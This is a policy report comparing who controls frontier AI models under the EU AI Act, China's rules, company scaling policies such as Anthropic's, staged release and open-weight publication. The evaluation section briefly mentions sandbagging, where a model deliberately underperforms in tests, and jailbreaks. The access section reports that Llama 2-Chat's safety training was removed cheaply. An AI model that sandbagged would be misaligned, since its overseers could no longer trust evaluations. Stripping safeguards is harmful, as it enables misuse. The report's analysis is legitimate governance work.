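# Who controls frontier AI under risk laws, staged release, open weights and company scaling thresholds

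## The main instruments and what it means to hold one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. One model can write essays and working code, analyse data and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems usually did a single job, such as ranking search results. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

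The skills that make these models useful can also make them dangerous. A model that writes good software can help someone write malware, and one that explains laboratory methods can help someone who wants a weapon. This has led to a long argument about who should decide whether a company may build such a model, when it may release it and to whom. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reports that as late as July 2024 a small number of for-profit companies made most release decisions, largely in private. Legislatures, regulators and security agencies have since taken over some of these decisions.

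In this report, an instrument is any rule or practice that determines whether, when and on what conditions a developer builds, uses or releases a model. The five most important kinds are risk classes written into law, thresholds that companies set for themselves, staged release, publication of a model's weights, and government review or orders. Their differences are easier to understand if we know what it means to hold a model and what anyone can measure about it.

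### Using a model and possessing it

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. In pre-training, the developer feeds a network huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. The finished weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

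Most users never have the file containing the model's weights. They type a request into an app, which sends it to the company's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. A business can connect its own software to the same servers through an application programming interface (API). In both cases, the weights stay with the company. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, investigate abuse, cut a customer off, update the safeguards and withdraw the model.

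Once someone downloads the weights, none of those powers apply to their copy, and they can retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Some companies let customers retrain hosted models through an API, and researchers have removed protections that way too, but the company can notice and revoke the customer's access.

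A developer also cannot take back published weights. A website that hosts the file can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies survive on other sites and private machines. This permanence also has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and researchers can study and adapt a system they could not afford to build.

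A company can keep a model entirely to itself, offer it only inside one app, open an API, allow retraining through that API, or publish the weights, with or without the training code and data. A thief can also publish the weights of a model that the company kept private, so protecting the weights counts among a model's safeguards, along with filters on requests and limits on who has access.

### What an evaluation can establish

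An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it fails or what effects it may have. Some are exams with fixed questions. In others, known as red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour, often by looking for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request to get around the model's safeguards.

The most direct evaluation for dangerous knowledge is an uplift study. Testers divide people with similar training into two groups and give both the same task, such as a series of laboratory planning steps. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use the model. The gap between their results estimates how much the model adds. The comparison group matters because a model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. Marginal risk applies the same idea to release decisions. It is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models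 and tools already make possible.

Results of this kind are rarely conclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which models often look more capable in tests than in practical work. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. And an evaluation covers only the version tested, so if someone retrains the weights afterwards, the old result is weak evidence about the new model.

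So somebody has to judge uncertain evidence. During 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. With the same results, a company more willing to take risks might have skipped the safeguards, and a more cautious one might have held the model back. Bateman and colleagues call such choices value judgments, so the people who run the tests need not be the people who act on the results, and the two groups may want different things.

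### What training compute measures

Evaluations take time and need a model to test, so lawmakers have settled on training compute, which a developer can calculate earlier. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

For a large language model the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this rule and several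 worked examples, including a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate the computing used from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Whichever method the developer picks, the European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. The total should include the computing spent on generating private artificial training data, even samples the developer threw away. It can leave out test runs and failed experiments.

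The Commission states the rule for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many modern models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, on any given token. For these models, the formula should count only active parameters, because the others add no computation.

Training compute is a rough sign of capability and is becoming less reliable. Better methods produce stronger models from the same compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when the model works through intermediate steps before answering. The training total leaves out this extra compute. Toh and Jain would therefore let a high compute count move a model into a stricter class, but never treat a low count as proof that it belongs in a lenient one, which seems right.

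### The five instruments

A law that sets risk classes sorts models by a legal test and attaches duties to each class. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision, and a developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

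Companies write their own thresholds into safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company promises to add stronger safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has reached a described level of dangerous ability.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps while keeping the weights or holding back the stronger versions. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic started the release of its Mythos model with a group of key partners because the model was exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws.

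Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though many come without the training code and data, and some carry licences that restrict their use.

Government review lets officials examine a model before its public release. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. A compulsory order is blunter than voluntary review. Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models,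 and the company had to disable both for all customers.

A single model can fall under several of these instruments at once. For example, a company may apply its own thresholds to a model that the law also classifies, show it to a government, and release it in stages.

### Five questions about control

These instruments can't be sorted simply into those that put governments in control and those that leave control with companies, because control has several parts that different parties can hold. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define it as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. They observe that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Outside evaluators, for example,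 can examine a model and warn about it but cannot halt it.

Their definition concerns decisions about a particular system. Someone also has to write the rule under which those decisions fall, and someone may later rewrite it. Five questions cover the whole chain:

1. Who sets the threshold, meaning the line that a model must cross before anything happens?
2. Who measures the model against it?
3. Who decides what follows?
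4. Who can reverse that decision?
5. Who can change the rule?

Drink-driving law divides control among several bodies. A legislature sets the blood alcohol limit, a police officer measures the driver's breath, a court decides on the penalty, and a higher court can overturn it. Only the legislature can change the limit if it turns out to be wrong. Buytaert (2026), the founder of the web publishing system Drupal, uses the same area of law in *Responsibility follows control* to argue that AI rules should bind each party at the point it controls. Buytaert notes that governments test drivers, license the bars that serve them, and set safety standards for carmakers.

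With company thresholds, the answer to all five questions can be the same company. Amazon wrote its own safety framework, and a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the procedure. The team that tests the models reports any breach of a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make the final decision on release. Amazon scored 10% in that evaluation for designating people to advise and challenge management on risk, because its framework lists several reviewers but no clear role of that kind.

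The American review scheme splits the same powers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test. The developer chooses whether to take part, and the White House order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, so the company still decides whether to release a model. The president can amend or revoke the order.

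The second question, who measures, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The party that measures often depends on the developer for access to the model and knowledge of how it was built. A formal right to set the threshold is of little use to an agency that cannot tell whether a model is above or below it. Toh and Jain compare three possible judges. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but without independent verification. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, though it would still depend on others to give it access and act on its findings.

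Question four depends on physical facts as much as on legal powers. A company that hosts a model can restore or withdraw access in a day. Once it has published the weights, neither the company nor a court can undo the release, so the last effective chance to block it is before publication.

These questions concern building, release and access. They leave out many everyday decisions about use, such as whether a bank lets a model approve payments. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that developers have their strongest claim to decide on release and access, because they may see a jump in dangerous ability before any customer could, while the organisation using a model has the stronger claim to decide what the model does there.

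### Model M

An invented example makes the instruments easier to compare. Model M has 300 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule above:

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 360 times the Commission's small example. Training on 10,000 H100-type chips running at half their peak speed would take about nine weeks. Even if the estimate is off by 30% in either direction, the true figure lies between about 1.9 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so M is still above the EU's line.

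The developer earns $2 billion a year, and some laws impose additional duties on companies above a certain revenue. Tests suggest that M would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, but its cyber skills are ordinary. We chose this profile so that M would be covered by a rule based on compute and by one based on help with biological weapons, but not by one based only on cyber skill.

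M is finished, and nobody outside the company has used it. The company could keep it for its own staff, offer it to a few partners, sell access to it through its own servers, or publish the weights. The instrument determines who makes that choice and who could overrule it.

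## The case for regulators: risk classes written into law

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, but much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would never have used the model or accepted its terms, and choosing a different supplier would not have protected them. People who live near a chemical plant are in a similar position, and the usual remedy is a law that lets them influence, through their representatives, how much risk the owner may impose.

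Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China, make the most consequential decisions, while the risks are worldwide. In one of their examples, a developer's choice of training data and its safety training determine whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, but offenders can produce the images wherever the model is available.

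A separate argument is that tests for dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to interpret them favourably, even if its staff are honest. A drug company also knows its product better than anyone and runs its own clinical trials, but a public agency decides whether the results justify selling the drug.

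Regulation needs a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable, so that the people exposed to it have a say, and an independent checker, so that companies don't judge their own products. The EU's AI Act, the most developed law that sets risk classes, often provides only the first. It defines the classes publicly but leaves the company to work out which one its product belongs in.

Few other governments have gone even that far. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI, as of 30 July 2026, in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. The sample excludes China and the United States, though some US states have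 passed their own laws.

A European law may protect someone in Kenya even though it cannot give them a vote. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether that protection reaches people outside Europe. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to European customers. Iradukunda argues that companies will adopt the European version globally, because the EU's safety measures for the most capable models apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market costs too much. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for changes made in training than for filters, which a company can switch on country by country.

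### How the AI Act sorts uses

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Act's current text. The Act classifies AI systems mainly by what they are for, and separately classifies general-purpose models by how capable they are.

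People usually divide uses into four classes, although the Act has no formal "minimal" class and simply places few duties on whatever remains.

| Class | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database; inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way | 2 February 2025 for most bans |
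| High-risk | Evaluating job applicants; scoring creditworthiness; safety components of lifts and medical devices | The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and complete a conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Providers and users must disclose that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most video games | Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, and may follow voluntary codes | 2 February 2025 |

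A system can fall into two classes at once. A chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure the applicants know they are talking to a machine.

The Omnibus added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system for either purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its general image generator and it lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for any prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

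### Who classifies and who certifies

Under the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

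A provider whose system is on that list can still take it out of the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
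- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to approve them first. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which it calls crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

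If hiring software only converts CVs into a standard format, its provider has a good case that this is a narrow procedural task. If it predicts how well each applicant would do the job, it is profiling people, and the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. A tool that sorts applications into folders by keyword is somewhere in between, and its class depends on the provider's own judgment until an authority reviews it.

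A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control.

Biometrics is the exception. A company selling facial recognition may assess its own system only if it has fully applied either the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If those do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to test and certify. The company can choose which notified body to use, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, in which case a public authority takes the notified body's place.

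For AI inside products such as medical devices, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law, which often involves a notified body. But the European Parliament and Council state that adding high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead.

The provider of a hiring or lending tool usually decides the tool's risk class and then certifies that the tool meets the requirements. National authorities act later. They can make a company fix a high-risk system that complies with every rule in the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, and they can have non-compliant systems withdrawn from the market. The Commission may extend outside certification to the other seven areas without a new law, though it must first consider whether there are enough notified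 bodies.

This is a reasonable way to regulate thousands of ordinary business tools, most of which could do only limited damage before an authority stepped in. But it does little to address the worry about companies judging their own products.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

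The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on harmonised standards and national enforcement authorities that were not ready in time. If the rules had started on schedule, companies would have had to prove that they met requirements whose technical details were unfinished.

The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and the Omnibus makes clear that selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Software changes often, so how many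 systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Providers of generative AI already on sale received a much shorter extension, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, sole charge of most AI applications that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of those applications needs outside certification before sale, the Commission is responsible for that too.

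Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, sees the repeated delays as a sign that the Act has faltered and thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The record supports his point about delay for high-risk uses, but the deadlines for frontier models have held. The question for those models is what the rules require.

### When a model carries systemic risk

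The Act's basic test for a systemic-risk model concerns capability. A model belongs in the class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since that is hard to establish quickly, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption decides who has to start the process and who has to prove what:

1. **Notification.** The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, so the two weeks can begin before training ends.
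2. **Rebuttal.** The provider may argue, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class.
3. **Designation.** The Commission can also put a model in the class when the provider has not notified it, or when the model used less compute. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

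When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers its size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but it must give new reasons.

This arrangement is harder to avoid than the rules for high-risk uses. A hiring software company can decide for itself that its product is exempt, but a frontier developer above the compute threshold has to persuade the Commission. The main weakness is that the threshold relies on compute, which is only a rough sign of capability.

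All providers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation, but not if they carry systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
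- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

These duties do not require providers to wait for permission. The Act also sets no level of dangerous ability at which a provider must keep a model off the market. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but leaves the limit on acceptable risk to a separate document.

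### How the Code of Practice divides the work

That document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

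The Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, hosts a copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, which includes the opening commitments in detail. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers, describes the safeguards required at each tier, and states which risks the company would consider acceptable. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which should give the AI Office some warning.

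Before a model goes on the market, the signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* include the commitment that matters most for control, which is that the signatory uses that comparison to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

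The company therefore writes the standard, measures the model against it and decides whether the model passes. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on how the company applied it. The Office can question either, but the Code does not require its approval before release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making companies write down their tiers beforehand. Providers choose the level of risk they will accept, but they cannot quietly relax it before an important launch. However, the Code also expects companies to keep their frameworks up to date, so a company could loosen a tier between one model and the next if it recorded and explained the change in a log. The protection then depends on whether the AI Office reads the log and objects.

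Letting companies write the tiers falls short of what the public-say argument calls for, though there are good reasons for it. Companies know their models best, and the methods for measuring these risks change every few months, far too quickly for legislation. Europe's elected institutions required a limit on risks such as a model helping with biological weapons, but left each developer to propose its own. Two companies could therefore sign the same Code, apply it honestly and reach opposite decisions about very similar models.

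Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Parliament and Council note, however, that codes of practice have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows the Code can therefore still have to answer to the Commission under the Act.

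### Powers since August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and other information from a provider. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers give the EU the independent check that the Code lacks, although the Office has to decide to use them. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit, because effective supervision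 required many more skilled people.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

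Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the response. It can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are strong compared with those of other regulators, but they mostly apply after release, partly because the Act exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market. Acting after release works fairly well for a hosted model but would do little about published weights.

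### China's check before launch

China requires approval at an earlier stage. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has built a registration process on this rule. The company does much of the testing, as in Europe, but it cannot open the service to the public until officials accept the filing.

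Officials who control release under the Measures do not necessarily check for the dangers that worry people most about frontier models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that the Measures apply to both open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour in advanced systems. The Measures also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own staff.

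Some experts in China want earlier tests for severe risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers at Renmin University and the University of Cambridge, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment whenever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut the system down. The report presents its writers' views, not the Chinese government's.

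The Chinese system also shows a limit to the argument for public authority. A state's power to block a release gives people exposed to the risks a say only if they can influence the state. A licensing system focused largely on content may protect a government from criticism as much as it protects the public from harm. The EU's institutions are more accountable, but they have chosen not to require approval before release.

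### Model M under the European rules

The developer of Model M, the invented example, wants to sell access to it in the EU. Training used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and passed the 10^25 threshold a little over three weeks into a run of about nine weeks. The company knew from its plans that this would happen, so it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of settling those plans, and at the latest about five weeks into the run.

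The company could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that M's cyber skills are ordinary. It would probably fail because of its own test results on M and biological weapons.

If the company has signed the Code, it must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting M on the market. If the framework treats this level of biological assistance as unacceptable without strong filters, the company has to add the filters and test again. If the framework sets the threshold for unacceptable risk higher, M may pass as it is. In both cases, the company reports its reasoning to the AI Office and may then release M without waiting for a reply.

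The AI Office could respond by evaluating M, and the Commission could then ask for better filters or for M's withdrawal. The company has revenue of $2 billion, so its maximum fine for a breach would be about $60 million. That is well below the cost of developing a leading model, so the company would probably worry more about losing access to the European market.

If another firm later builds a hiring tool on M, the rules for high-risk uses will apply to that firm from December 2027. The same rules would apply if the firm had used a much smaller model.

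The five questions about control have these answers for M:

1. **Who sets the threshold?** The European Parliament and Council chose the compute figure that puts M in the systemic-risk class. The company sets the risk tiers that determine whether M is safe enough to release.
2. **Who measures the model against it?** The company calculates the compute and runs the safety tests. The AI Office can run its own evaluation or appoint experts, but it does not have to.
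3. **Who decides what follows?** The company decides whether to release M. The Commission can afterwards have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
4. **Who can reverse that decision?** The company can withdraw M from its servers at any time, and the Commission can press it to do so. The company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. If it had published M's weights, nobody could fully reverse the release.
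5. **Who can change the rule?** The Commission can alter the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, which they may extend by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether. Larger changes need a new law like the Omnibus. The company can revise its own risk tiers much faster, provided it records its reasons and tells the AI Office.

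## The case for developers: capability thresholds that companies set for themselves

The AI Act leaves each developer to set its own limits on acceptable risk, and some had already done so. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, nine months before the EU adopted the Act. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

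One argument for letting developers set these limits is that they can test a model during training, before any regulator or customer has access to it. They also know how they trained the model and where a test score might be misleading. If a result worries them, they can restrict access that same day.

Developers can also fix a bad rule quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the policy's changelog. In May it rewrote a threshold for chemical and biological weapons because the old wording did not track the threat closely enough. The EU, by comparison, had to pass a law to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems.

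A law also can't sensibly demand a safeguard that nobody has built. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block help with weapons. It switched on the full protections in May 2025 and reports that the cost was reasonable. Some other companies have added similar classifiers. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

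Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have done this. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and a framework is easier to copy than a burdensome limit, but rivals did publish frameworks that no law then required.

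Anthropic states in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Its case for letting developers set their own thresholds is mainly that they can act while everyone else is still getting organised.

### How an if-then rule works

A company's capability threshold is a conditional promise, made before the company knows how a model will perform. Crane operators follow a similar rule when they stop lifting at a set wind speed. The firm chooses that speed in advance because someone halfway through a job with a deadline will tend to find reasons to carry on.

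To write such a rule, a company has to describe the dangerous ability, decide what evidence would show that a model has it, and describe the safeguards. It also has to decide what happens if a model develops the ability before the safeguards are ready. A rule that lets the company continue anyway describes a plan but does not limit the company.

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. Its rules on release were aimed mainly at stopping people with modest resources and expertise from getting chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards those models would need.

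GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment remained in version 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

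Precise rules turned out to be awkward to follow. Anthropic's public history of the policy includes a review of the first year, in which the company reported finishing one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably right. But it responded to two of them by loosening the rules, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

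Another change, in May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that same month. The company reasoned that a jailbreak available to everyone would do more to spread biological weapons knowledge than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That is plausible for this danger, but the company still narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

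### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, and they are stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge.

Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have clear evidence of danger to take to governments and rivals. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, other companies and governments had little reason to follow.

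Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

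The remaining reason is competition. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but wanted to prepare for it.

The new policy therefore lists separately, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic tries to promote the industry recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. It kept a narrower promise to delay in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

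The gap between Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans is small for some dangers and very large for others. When AI takes over much of AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and show that its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold consists of security projects, logging, tests and reports. These would help, but the company could complete them all and still be unable to make the case it recommends.

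Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, records the exchange that followed in October 2026. Amodei replied by listing decisions that required sacrifices, including support for California's safety law, very aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

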